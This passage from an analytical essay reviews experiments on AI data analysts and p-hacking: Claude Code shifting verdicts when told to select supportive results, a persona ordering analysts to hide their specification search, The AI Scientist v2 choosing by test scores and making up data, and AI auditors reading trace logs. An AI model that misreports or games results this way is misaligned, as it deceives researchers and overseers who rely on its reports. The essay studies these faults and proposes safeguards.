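The instruction to select supportive results had a much larger effect on Claude Code's verdicts. It also changed some of the agent's methods. For example, Claude Code used clustered standard errors less often. These allow for similarities among people in the same country, and leaving them out usually makes results look more certain than they are. But the changes in method had little effect on the estimates overall. The share that significantly supported the hypothesis rose by seven percentage points, which was within the margin of error.

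Claude Code could change its verdict without new estimates because some of its existing ones already supported the hypothesis. Under the standard instructions, it ran an average of 53 specifications. If about 19% of these significantly supported the hypothesis, a typical run contained about ten supportive results. The agent only needed to give those results more weight in its conclusion.

Codex's verdicts hardly changed, but the share of its estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. This seems to be weak evidence that the instruction steered Codex's choice of specifications, because an analyst looking for support would likely produce fewer contradictory results. Alizadeh and colleagues instead take the fall as a sign that the instruction did not steer that choice. The confidence intervals overlap, so the fall may also be chance.

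### Decision rules that the agent ignored

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change of verdict mainly to missing decision rules. Under the standard instructions, 11 of its 20 plans stated a rule for reaching a verdict. When the team told it to select supportive results, only eight stated one. Without a rule, the agent could decide afterwards what counted as support.

However, their figures suggest that this is only a small part of the explanation. They report that at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule ended in support. Since 18 runs did so in total, at least six of the other eight did too.

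| Claude Code's plan | Support verdicts, standard instructions | Support verdicts, told to select supportive results |
|---|---|---|
| States a decision rule | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |
| States no decision rule | 2 of 9 | 10 to 12 of 12 |

Under the instruction, support became Claude Code's usual verdict whether or not the plan contained a rule. If the instruction had worked only by making Claude Code omit more rules, the number of support verdicts would have risen from two to about three (12 × 2/9 ≈ 2.7). Codex's results are also evidence against that explanation, because none of its plans under the standard instructions stated a rule, yet it seldom concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. A missing rule lets an analyst overstate its findings, but something else must make it do so.

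Claude Code seems to have stopped applying its rules as well as writing fewer of them. Ten of its conclusions quoted a rule from the plan under the standard instructions, but only two did under the instruction to select. In three runs, it loosened the standard. In one of these, it adopted a rule after seeing the results and declared support because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the predicted direction. The effects came from the same surveys and countries, so one accident in the data could have pushed many of them the same way. If they had been independent, the result would have been strong evidence, since 18 coin flips give 16 or more heads less than 0.1% of the time.

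Registering a decision rule, as Phelps proposes, will therefore do little unless someone checks that the conclusion follows the rule. A simple safeguard would be software that calculates the verdict from the rule and the table of estimates and flags any report whose text states a different one.

The experiment used one research question and two agents, and the team classified the verdicts by hand. The instruction's exact wording is unclear, because the team describes it in their methods section as an order to audit the earlier null result but quotes an order to select supportive results in their results section. No human teams received either order, so the experiment cannot show whether Claude Code is more obliging than a junior researcher.

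### Orders to search for support

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) put AI analysts under heavier pressure and used three datasets. The hypotheses were that football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programming tasks take longer, and that people's policy views are more closely tied to their political identity if they watch more television news. For each hypothesis, the team specified the quantity to estimate but let the analyst choose how to clean the data, which variables to control for and what model to fit.

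The researchers used four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models) and gave each AI analyst one of five personas. An AI auditor, also running Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run and rejected analyses with serious faults, such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

| Persona | What the analyst was to do or believe | Runs the auditor rejected |
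|---|---|---|
| Negative | Suspect that the hypothesis is false | 21% |
| Standard | Analyse the data rigorously | 23% |
| Positive | Be convinced that the hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search widely and make the most supportive defensible specification the main result | 53% |
| Strong confirmation-seeking | Do the same, maximise the evidence in any way possible and not mention this in the report | 57% |

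Analysts given the strong confirmation-seeking persona declared the hypothesis supported far more often than those given the negative persona. The gap was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming, with football in between. The audit reduced the gap but did not eliminate it, so some steered analyses were good enough to pass.

The negative and positive personas differed much less, even though the user in the positive persona needed the result to complete a manuscript for a leading journal. The positive persona also included instructions to use sound methods and be honest about the strength of the evidence, which may have counteracted this pressure. Still, the user's ambition and confidence had only a modest effect when the user did not ask for a search.

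The confirmation-seeking persona came with unusually detailed instructions for p-hacking. Analysts were to try many transformations, subgroups and models, use one-sided tests, avoid correcting for the number of tests, and include only supportive robustness checks. A one-sided test looks for an effect only in the predicted direction, so it can turn a p-value of 0.08 into 0.04. But the instructions also called the exercise a stress test and required the report to describe it as exploratory. A report that openly presents the strongest possible case for a hypothesis need not mislead anyone. The strong version of the persona is more troubling because it also ordered analysts not to disclose this.

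The persona's effect varied by model. The auditor rejected 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's analyses under the standard persona and 48% under the strong confirmation-seeking one, compared with 29% and 84% for Qwen3 Coder. But a high rejection rate protects readers only if someone runs the audit, and a user who wants a positive result can keep generating analyses until one passes. The audit also depends on the auditor's standard for a reasonable analysis, and one of the analysts was the same model as the auditor.

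Specifying the methods more tightly may leave less room for steering. Bertran and colleagues gave their AI analysts the written methods of one human team that had studied the football data, and let them depart from those methods where they saw good reason. Their estimates clustered around the human team's. The study tested only one specification, though, and a fair test of this safeguard would also need analysts told to find support for the hypothesis.

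### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in the interpretation and not the estimates. However, Bertran and colleagues found that confirmation-seeking analysts also reported smaller p-values for the football and programming data, so their numerical results differed too. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in what each team measured.

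Alizadeh and colleagues counted every specification an agent ran, while Bertran and colleagues recorded only the main result of each run. Suppose an analyst tries five specifications and gets effects of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3. Under neutral instructions, it presents the middle result, 1, as its main finding. Under pressure, it runs the same five and presents 3. The average of all five is 1 in both cases, so Alizadeh and colleagues' method would detect no change, while Bertran and colleagues' method would show that the estimate had tripled.

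The instructions also differed. Bertran and colleagues replaced the neutral instructions with ones telling the analyst to search for the most supportive specification and put it first. Alizadeh and colleagues asked for supportive results but also required the agent to follow its plan, avoid tuning and supply a full table of effects. An agent trying to obey all these instructions might run a normal analysis and satisfy the request for support only in its conclusion. Differences between the models could also matter, since Codex and Claude Code responded very differently to the same instruction.

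The television data suggest that verdicts can change more than estimates in both experiments. The p-values in those data varied widely under every persona and differed little between personas, yet the analysts' support rates were 34 points apart. Researchers could settle the question by recording all the specifications, the main estimate and the verdict from the same runs. Alizadeh and colleagues may already have the data needed, because their agents saved a table of results and a written conclusion for each run.

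In both experiments, telling an analyst what to believe had much less effect than telling it what to find. However, an experiment by the economist Scott Cunningham, discussed in his post *AI Agents and the Minimum Wage* (2026), suggests that hints can be enough to change an analyst's results. He gave 300 Claude agents data on minimum wages and employment, and primed some of them to expect job losses. According to *Scott's Mixtape*, in the index Personal Learnings, these agents changed their methods and reported larger losses with more confidence.

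Some of these changes altered the question the agents were answering. For instance, agents extended the period to include federal increases in the minimum wage, and used the size of each increase instead of simply comparing places with and without one. Each choice is defensible, but the resulting estimate describes a different set of workers and wage changes. Bertran and colleagues had prevented this by fixing the quantity to estimate, which may be why beliefs had so little effect in their experiment. The wording of the hint probably matters too, because priming an agent to expect a negative number is closer to asking for one than giving it a political opinion is.

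### Selection that nobody requested

An AI system can also report selectively when its user has expressed no preference. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two systems that automate machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both run several experiments and score them internally to choose which one to develop or report.

Machine learning researchers normally split their data into three parts. They train a model on the training data, choose between versions using the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version works. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, that score will partly reflect luck, much as a p-hacked result does.

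Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects from each system and took five experiments from each project, ranked from best to worst on all three parts of the data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choices as before. The table shows how often each system chose the top and bottom experiments over 200 trials in each condition.

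| Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory: best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory: worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist v2: best in training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist v2: worst in training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst validation results about half the time. A careful researcher might hesitate over an experiment that did well in validation and badly on the test, because the mismatch could indicate a mistake, but that would be a reason to investigate and hardly justifies choosing the experiment with the worst validation results so often.

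The systems could make this error because their designers gave the scoring step access to the test results. Withholding those results until the end would prevent the error, whatever the underlying model had learned in training. The scoring step is also separate from approval training, since it chooses between experiments during a project and does not change the model.

Other odd choices did not consistently make the results look better. Luo and colleagues invented two equally valid measures of accuracy and corrupted some of the test data so that one measure would give a worse result than the other. When the task description listed shape-weighted accuracy first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the worse result. When the other measure came first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both. It seems to have chosen measures by their order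 in the list rather than by their results.

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes analysts who lack the ability to find the truth from analysts who depart from it under pressure. Agent Laboratory's choice of measure looks like a lack of ability, while Claude Code's change of verdict on the immigration data looks like a response to pressure. Errors from a lack of ability need not favour positive results, but they can still exaggerate them. In another test, Luo and colleagues mislabelled 20% or 30% of the examples, which should have limited accuracy to about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of 20 runs. It had used only part of the data or made up new data, and its papers did not always disclose this.

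Cunningham looked for p-hacking in a much larger set of papers, which AI agents had written without human guidance for Project APE at the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab. According to *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026), Claude Code does most of the project's work, other models act as referees, and an AI judge compares the papers with published economics research. Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026) reproduces a summary in which Cunningham describes extracting all 651 papers and sending them to OpenAI for analysis.

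Cunningham initially reported signs of p-hacking but later retracted the claim as an artefact of rounding, according to Personal Learnings. Rounding can easily mislead tests for p-hacking, which often look for a suspicious number of results just past the threshold for significance. That threshold is normally a ratio of estimate to standard error of about 1.96. If a table gives an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the ratio appears to be 2, just past the threshold, but the unrounded ratio could be anything from about 1 to 5.

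The retraction leaves open whether the papers contain p-hacking, and finished papers are a poor place to look for dropped analyses. In the minimum-wage post, also on Personal Learnings, Cunningham describes the lab's agents as cautious writers who are honest about what they find. This is an economist's impression from reading the papers, not a measurement, but it is some evidence against the idea that agents exaggerate whenever nobody stops them.

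### What trace logs reveal

Luo and colleagues also tested whether trace logs make selective reporting easier to detect, using an AI auditor based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each of four faults, they assembled 100 cases with the fault and 100 without. The faults were selecting results by test score, choosing unsuitable benchmarks, misusing measures, and letting test data leak into training.

The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the trace logs and code. Its accuracy in detecting selection of results by test score, the closest of the four to p-hacking, rose from 53.5% to 70%. It caught 67% of these cases with the logs and 32% without them.

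These figures make the auditor seem more useful than it would be in practice, because half of the cases contained a fault. With the logs, it also wrongly flagged 27% of the sound projects for selecting results by test score. If 10% of 1,000 submitted papers had this fault, the auditor would correctly flag 67 of the 100 faulty papers and wrongly flag 243 of the other 900, so only about 22% of the flagged papers would have the fault. An editor could use the audit to decide which papers need a closer look, but not to reject them.

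The test may also have been easier than real auditing. Some faults rarely or never appeared in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand and edited the logs to match. An agent that tried to hide its selection might leave fewer traces. But a newer auditor would probably do better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The finding that logs help is more reliable than the exact accuracy, because the same auditor was tested with and without them.

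Logs were also useful in the minimum-wage experiment, where Cunningham found from Claude Code's session files that the primed agents had abandoned specifications that contradicted the expected result. Personal Learnings notes that neither referees nor pre-registration would have exposed this.

A log of discarded analyses would be less help with a case like Claude Code's verdicts on immigration, where the agent reported its estimates but drew a conclusion that most of them did not support. An auditor could detect this by comparing the conclusion with the results table and any decision rule in the plan. Checking only the code and estimates, or reading only the conclusion, would miss it.

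### Obedience, imitation or approval

None of these experiments shows that approval training makes AI analysts favour positive results. When researchers tell an agent to select supportive results and it does, the simplest explanation is that it is following instructions. It might also be imitating published papers, most of which report support for their hypotheses, or it might have learned during training that evaluators prefer reports that confirm what the user hopes to find.

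These explanations predict different behaviour when the user states a hope but gives no order. The predictions in the table are for an analyst with only one of the three tendencies, working on a mix of datasets with and without a real effect.

| Tendency | User states no hope | User hopes for an effect | User hopes for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedience to explicit instructions | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
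| Imitation of published papers | Too many effects | Too many effects | Too many effects |
| Agreement with the user | Accurate | Too many effects | Too many null results |

The results so far fit obedience best. Claude Code rarely declared support under the standard instructions, and stated beliefs had little effect in the experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues and by Bertran and colleagues. But the immigration task mentioned an earlier null result, which could have offset any habit of imitating positive papers. Neither experiment included instructions to search for a null result, so they don't show whether an assistant would hide a real effect as readily as it exaggerates a weak one.

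Obedience might itself come partly from approval training, because evaluators tend to mark down responses that ignore instructions. A test therefore needs to compare the same model before and after approval training, and to include orders as well as hopes. Let $S$ be the share of verdicts that support the hypothesis on datasets with no real effect. The contribution of approval training to agreement is then

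$$(S_{\text{after, hope}} - S_{\text{after, neutral}}) - (S_{\text{before, hope}} - S_{\text{before, neutral}})$$

Suppose that before approval training, the model declares support for an effect in 10% of neutral runs and 15% of runs in which the user hopes for one, and that after training the figures are 10% and 35%. The user's hope then adds 25 percentage points instead of five, so approval training has contributed 20. The same comparison, with the hope replaced by an order to select supportive results, would measure how much approval training contributes to obedience.

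Further training of any kind might change a model's behaviour, so the experiment also needs a comparison group. Researchers could train two copies of the same model for equally long on the same research tasks. Evaluators of the first copy would see only its reports, while evaluators of the second would also see the trace log and know whether the data contained a real effect. If only the first copy became more inclined to confirm the user's hopes, the cause would be approval from evaluators who cannot check the work.

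A model that has not yet learned to follow instructions may be unable to complete an analysis. Researchers could instead give every version the same table of 50 finished estimates and measure how likely it is to continue the report with "support" or "lack of support". This would test only the verdict, but that is where Claude Code changed most. Versions that can run code could then do the full analysis, to show whether training also affects the choice of specifications. Outside researchers could do this with open models whose developers release a version from each stage of training, as Yang and colleagues did for sycophancy in conversation.

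## When another analysis costs almost nothing

Data analysis used to take enough work to limit both p-hacking and the reporting of null results. AI analysts now do much of this work cheaply. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used agents to test how far the main findings of ten management papers depended on the choice of analysis, at a median cost of $56 per paper. Such low costs could lead to more false positives, more published null results, or both.

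### More tries, more false positives

For $k$ independent tests of an effect that does not exist, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

If there is no real effect, the chance that at least one independent test is significant at the 5% level is 56% for 16 tests and 93% for 53. In Alizadeh and colleagues' immigration comparison, human teams averaged about 16 specifications and Claude Code runs about 53. An analyst who reports all 53 doesn't mislead readers, because they can see that two or three should be significant by chance.

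Real specifications share the same data, so their results are correlated, which lowers the figures. If every pair of test statistics had a correlation of 0.9, the chance would be about 15% for 16 specifications and 20% for 53. Hundreds of nearly identical regressions therefore add little to the risk. New outcomes and subgroups add more because their results are less correlated.

*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* (2026) assumes that a cost limits p-hacking. This cost rises as researchers move the reported estimate further from the honest one, partly because the search takes longer. In one version, moving the estimate by a distance $d$ costs $\kappa d^2$, so a researcher who values publication at $V$ will move it by at most $\sqrt{V/\kappa}$. An assistant that cuts $\kappa$ to a hundredth of its old value raises that limit tenfold. The data may not yield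 an estimate that extreme under any specification. Researchers who fear for their reputations may also stop sooner, but that fear depends on someone being able to find out about the search.

Cheap runs are also riskier in some fields than in others. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) notes that the risk depends on the number of defensible choices as well as on how quick and cheap another try is. Machine learning benchmarks are cheap to run, but their standard test sets leave researchers fewer choices. Experiments on the behaviour of AI agents take seconds and cost pennies per run, and they leave many choices open, including the wording of the prompt, the version of the model and the rule for retrying a failed run. Readers of the published paper can't detect many of these choices.

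### What three favourable tests are worth

Authors usually try to reassure readers with robustness checks, which are alternative specifications that give a similar result. Sekeres, in *Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, models what happens to this reassurance when tests become cheap. A hypothesis has a probability $\pi$ of being true. Each test of it comes out favourable with probability $\beta$ if it is true and $\alpha$ if it is false. The researcher runs $n$ tests and shows the editor $k$ favourable ones. The probability that the hypothesis is true is then

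$$\frac{\pi A_1}{\pi A_1 + (1-\pi) A_0}$$

where $A_1$ is the chance that $n$ tests of a true hypothesis yield at least $k$ favourable results, and $A_0$ is the same chance for a false one.

Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true, tests have a false positive rate of 5% and a power of 50%, and the journal asks for three favourable tests.

| Tests the researcher ran | Chance of three favourable tests if true | Chance if false | Probability that the hypothesis is true |
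|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.01% | 99% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 1.2% | 90% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 7.5% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 88% | 11% |

After 100 tests, the three favourable ones raise the probability only from 10% to 11%. The editor receives the same three results in every row, so they can't tell which row applies.

A journal that knew how many tests the author had run could require a share of them, rather than a fixed number, to be favourable. If that share were a quarter, the probability would be about 98% after 20 tests and almost 100% after 100. But journals rarely know the total, and authors who have hidden most of their tests have no reason to disclose it.

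### Letting the reader choose the tests

Sekeres proposes that the editor pick the tests instead. Suppose there are 100 reasonable tests and the author has run all of them. A true hypothesis will have about 50 favourable results and a false one about five, so the author can find three in either case. If the editor draws three tests at random, all three will be favourable 12.5% of the time for a true hypothesis and about 0.01% of the time for a false one. When all three are favourable, the hypothesis is again 99% likely to be true, however many tests the author ran.

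The editor therefore learns more from who picked the tests than from how many the paper reports. An author who ran 100 tests and chose which to report would need 14 favourable results to be as convincing as three favourable results from tests the editor picked at random.

A rule that all three results must be favourable would reject most true hypotheses, so a sensible editor would ask for more tests and tolerate some failures. For a claim to be at least 90% likely to be true, Sekeres's formula requires at least four favourable results out of ten. About 83% of true hypotheses and 0.1% of false ones would pass.

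These figures assume that the tests are independent, which Sekeres describes as a failing of the analysis. If the three random tests always gave the same result, they would count as one test, and the probability would be 53% instead of 99%. Random choice also can't help if every reasonable specification has the same flaw. In the tutoring study, if the schools that joined the scheme had also hired attendance officers, all 100 regressions might show an effect that had nothing to do with tutoring.

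Somebody must also write the list of reasonable tests before anyone knows the results. Authors who write it afterwards can leave out the tests that fail, and a random draw from the remaining tests is no better than the author's own selection.

Searching across hypotheses is harder to prevent. Suppose each hypothesis has only ten reasonable tests, and the editor sees all ten and requires four to be favourable. A researcher who tries 1,000 false hypotheses still has a 64% chance of finding at least one that passes. Testing that many would once have taken several careers, but a group of agents could do it in a few days. The editor therefore needs to know how many hypotheses the researcher tried. OpenAI gave this kind of total when it disclosed how many mathematics problems its model had attempted.

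### Seven thousand robustness checks

*Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, by the blogger dyb, summarises a longer paper in which Sekeres and the statistician Nic Fishman estimate how many checks a journal would need if it kept counting them. They timed Claude Code at 14 minutes to reproduce a paper's main analysis, about 1/172 of the 40 hours taken by the fastest human reanalysis in a large replication project. The typical economics paper in their sample reported 50 regressions. To keep false findings at 5% of those it accepts, a journal would have to require about 7,000 favourable checks instead of 50.

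Fishman and Sekeres use the figure of 7,000 checks to argue that journals should stop counting checks, since no author could sensibly produce that many and no referee could read them. They want researchers to fix a machine-readable list of reasonable specifications before seeing any results. A second agent would review the list, and software would then run every specification and keep a record. Ordinary preregistration usually commits a researcher to one analysis, whereas this proposal would commit them to reporting the whole set.

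According to dyb, Fishman and Sekeres prove that a stricter significance threshold is a less effective remedy than requiring more disclosure. If the threshold were 0.5% instead of 5%, a researcher running 100 independent tests of a false hypothesis would still have a 39% chance of at least one significant result, and one running 1,000 would have a 99% chance. Researchers would respond to the stricter threshold by running more tests, which now takes very little effort.

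The figure of 7,000 depends on two uncertain estimates. The first is the cost ratio, which comes from one timed run. The average human reanalysis took 13 days, which would make the saving larger, but a human reanalysis may involve more than reproducing a result, which would make the saving smaller. The second is that about 85% of a paper's checks are independent, which is based on how closely each specification's result resembled the next one's. That seems high for analyses of one dataset, since a chance feature of the sample could push all the results the same way without making neighbouring ones especially alike. More correlation would make a search less productive, so a journal would need fewer checks, but even requiring 1,000 would be unworkable.

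### Null results become cheap too

The same tools could also help publish some null results that researchers never write up. Nine of 26 TESS researchers had turned to other work. If that share was typical, about 11 of the 31 unwritten null results went unwritten for this reason. If an assistant had drafted those 11 papers and journals had accepted them at the same rate as other papers reporting null results, about 34% of null results would have been published instead of 21%.

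Some of the fifteen who expected rejection might have submitted too. A researcher who thinks a paper has a 10% chance of acceptance won't spend a month writing it but might spend an afternoon. Faster drafting therefore makes pessimism about journals less likely to deter researchers from submitting, even if they remain pessimistic.

There is some evidence that agents will write such papers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents carried out two machine learning projects. They started with "more marketable claims" but dropped them in favour of negative results. The researchers read the agents' raw exchanges with the model and all the code, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. Some of their collaborators thought the agents had settled on a negative result too early, which would also be a fault. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and one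 had no figures in its main text. Two projects are too few to show how often agents behave this way.

Null results that are easy to produce can also mislead. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same American health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to use defensible methods, and both succeeded.

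| | Change in depression score for 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent told to find a link | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 |
| Agent told to find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 |

Fa and Culjak present these as conflicting conclusions, but the second interval contains the first estimate. The second agent's analysis differed mainly in being less precise, with an interval more than twice as wide. Anyone who wants a null result can get one by choosing a method too imprecise to detect the effect. Readers can notice this if the report gives the interval, but not if it says only "no association". The first agent's estimate, a change of 0.045 points on a depression questionnaire that runs from 0 to 27, is far too small to matter to a patient.

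The example includes only one run per agent, so it can't show how often such searches succeed. The AI analysts in the experiments described earlier were never asked for a null result, but this example shows that an agent can search for one when told to.

Fa and Culjak propose that an agent that can produce a supportive analysis with almost no effort should also look for the analysis most likely to refute the claim. Researchers used to have a reasonable excuse for skipping such a test, because it took time they could have spent writing. Fa and Culjak suggest that journals ask for a runnable analysis with each submission and that reviewers use agents to try to refute its main claim.

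*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) suggests that reviewers would often succeed. In the study, agents varied the analyses behind published finance claims. On average, 81% of results supported a claim under the papers' own specifications, compared with 64% when the agents changed one choice and 47% when they changed three or more. In 42% of cases, the papers did not discuss the choices that the agents considered most threatening.

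Both p-hacking and good judgment would produce this pattern. If the original researchers picked the best method for their data, changing three of their choices would usually make the analysis worse and more likely to miss a real effect. The failure to discuss threatening choices is more worrying, because a careful author could have defended them in a sentence or two.

### Logged searches and hidden data

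A researcher can also let an agent search freely and make the search public. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, tried this when combining 23 forecasters' predictions of euro area growth into one forecast. A simple average of such predictions is famously hard to beat.

Shin let the agent edit only one script. A separate script scored each version on data up to 2016, and a log recorded every attempt, including failures. The agent kept a change only if it improved the score. After three searches totaling 661 attempts, Shin collected the data for 2017 to 2025 and tested each search's final method on them once. In the table, a figure below 1 means smaller errors than the simple average.

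| Search | Attempts | Error on the search data | Error on the later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 228 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 201 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three searches seemed to have found a better method, but the third one's method did worse than the simple average on the later data. The other two methods lost much of their advantage, though not all of it. The second had appeared to cut the error by half but cut it by only about a fifth on the later data, and 36 quarters were too few for even that improvement to be statistically significant.

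The log was instead useful for showing when the searches drifted from the original task, which all three did as easy gains ran out. Shin had told the agent to tune one method and not to combine it with others, but had also encouraged radical approaches if progress stalled. A reader with only the final script would have had to guess how the agent arrived at it.

Hidden data lose their value if the researcher repeatedly tests results on them. A false positive has only a 2.5% chance of being significant in the same direction in new data, but if the researcher tests ten unrelated false positives on the same hidden data, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. Shin prevented this during the search by keeping the later data out of the agent's workspace, but the language model may have learned from its training data how the euro area economy performed after 2016.

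A simpler weakness of logs is that users can withhold them. Someone who runs five searches can hand over only the log of the best one, and it will look complete. Logs are therefore most useful for exposing hidden searches when someone other than the author keeps them, such as a journal that runs the agent itself or a registry that records each search when it starts.

Hidden data are less useful when a language model produces them, for example by labelling thousands of newspaper articles as friendly or hostile to immigrants. The researcher can then adjust the prompt until the labels show the expected trend. One way to prevent this is to register the prompt and the analysis, and promise to run them on the first suitable model released afterwards, because nobody can adjust a prompt to suit a model that does not exist yet. But the new model might have the same quirks as the old one, so a prompt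 that exploits them could still produce the expected trend.

### Why counting specifications misleads

Even when agents publish every specification they ran, readers can be misled by counting the significant ones. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, the computer scientist Jessica Hullman describes asking Claude Code to reproduce one of her own studies and vary the analysis. The agent did the work quickly and summarised it by reporting how often the results were significant. Hullman objects that specifications are not random draws from anything, so the frequency has no clear meaning.

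The objection applies to the earlier example, in which 10 of 50 specifications show that tutoring raised attendance. If someone adds 50 trivial variations on one of those ten, support rises from 20% to 60% (60 of 100) without any new information. An agent can write 50 variations in a minute, and it might do so without intending to mislead, because some choices are easier to vary than others.

This also affects Sekeres's random audits, because the chance of drawing a favourable test depends on how many near-duplicates of it are on the list. Grouping similar specifications before drawing would help, but someone would have to decide which ones are similar.

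Asking which choices change the result is more informative than counting how many specifications give a significant one. Suppose the scheme's effect on attendance appears only in the ten specifications that ignore pupils' attendance in the previous year. Pupils who already attended more might have been more likely to join the scheme, so the other 40 specifications are probably right, and probably would be even if there were only four of them. Reaching this conclusion requires knowing something about schools, which the count can't provide.

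### Hidden runs and scarce readers

Whether easier analysis improves the literature depends largely on how many of the extra results are made public. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* models how a scientific community's confidence in a claim changes with each published result. In the model, false claims often become accepted as fact unless journals publish enough negative results, and p-hacking makes this worse.

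A simple calculation shows how much worse. Suppose readers believe that every study has a 5% false positive rate and 80% power. A positive result then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8/0.05 = 16, and a negative result multiplies them by 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21. Let $f$ be the real false positive rate, and assume that journals publish every positive result. Readers' confidence in a false claim will tend to fall only if the share of negative results that journals publish is greater than

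$$\frac{f \ln 16}{(1-f)\ln 4.75}$$

When $f$ is 5%, as readers believe, this share is about 9%. If hidden searches raise $f$ to 20%, it becomes 44%. The TESS researchers published 21% of their null results, which would be enough in the first case and far too little in the second. Easier analysis could raise both $f$ and the share of null results that are published. If an assistant got half of all null results published, that would more than offset a fourfold rise in false positives, but if researchers used it mainly for private searches, the literature would get worse.

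Publishing more also uses up human readers' attention, which AI tools do not increase. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) shows how this can weaken a journal's screening even if nobody p-hacks. Editors can reserve thorough reviews for ambitious papers, which deters researchers with weak results if the extra work takes more time than the review is worth to them. Suppose a thorough review is worth ten hours of work to such a researcher. If the ambitious paper takes 40 extra hours to write, the researcher submits a modest version. If an agent reduces the extra work to two hours, the researcher submits the ambitious one, and the editor has to divide the same number of reviewers among more papers that look strong.

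Journals may not be overwhelmed yet. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 between a quarter and a half of economics working papers contained AI writing, and the number of working papers was growing substantially, but submissions to journals and conferences had risen less. *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research* predicts that much of the new work will be good. If so, charging authors for reviews or treating the extra papers as spam would discard useful results.

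Agents can take over some of the checking. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated check on the data and code behind 4,452 articles in five economics journals. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. No team of referees could have checked so many. But a discrepancy may not change a paper's conclusion, so someone still has to work out which of the 3,460 matter.

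In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) distinguishes using AI to check a paper's basic integrity, such as whether the references exist and the code reproduces the stated results, from using it to judge the paper's scientific worth by its robustness or preregistration. Integrity checks can identify papers that need fixing, but Hullman argues that filtering out bad science by robustness or preregistration would hold science back. If editors used such a filter, authors would also have a new target, since an agent can try specifications until the paper passes an automated robustness test as easily as it can try them until p is below 0.05.

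A shortage of attention probably affects null results most, because few people look for them. A null result in row 4,000 of an appendix is public, but a researcher planning the same study is unlikely to find it. The searchable databases of null results that Chauhan proposes would help more than longer appendices, because people and AI assistants could look up one question without reading everything else.

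## Fluent writing and spin

Busy readers often stop at the abstract, so its wording can influence them more than the paper's tables. A researcher can preregister the analysis, publish the null result and still word the abstract so that most readers think the treatment worked. Doing this convincingly takes some writing skill, which AI assistants now provide to anyone who uses them.

### One null result, three wordings

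Suppose attendance rose from 90.0% to 91.4% among pupils in the tutoring scheme, and from 90.0% to 91.0% among similar pupils outside it. The rise was 0.4 percentage points larger in the scheme, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.6 to 1.4. A plain abstract would report no clear effect and give the interval. A spun abstract could use any of the following sentences.

| Wording | What is wrong with it |
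|---|---|
| "Attendance rose significantly among tutored pupils." | It compares the pupils with their own past and omits that the others improved almost as much |
| "Tutoring significantly raised attendance among older girls." | It reports one subgroup out of thirty and omits the main result |
| "Tutoring is a promising way to improve attendance." | It treats an unclear result as a success |

The sentences about tutored pupils and older girls mislead because of what the abstract leaves out. Both could be accurate, so a fact-checker could check each one and find no errors.

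Medical researchers use all these forms. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry*, a 2023 review, found spin in 40 of 51 abstracts whose main outcome was not significant. In the results sections, the most common form was comparing patients with their own earlier condition, which appeared in 11 abstracts. Only one relied on a subgroup.

Authors can also present a null result as proof that two treatments are equally good. *Study Design and Quality of Reporting of Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of trials for chronic hives, quotes a paper that found no significant difference between two drugs and concluded that one was "at least as effective" as the other. That conclusion needs a narrow confidence interval to support it.

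### How common spin is, and what it does to readers

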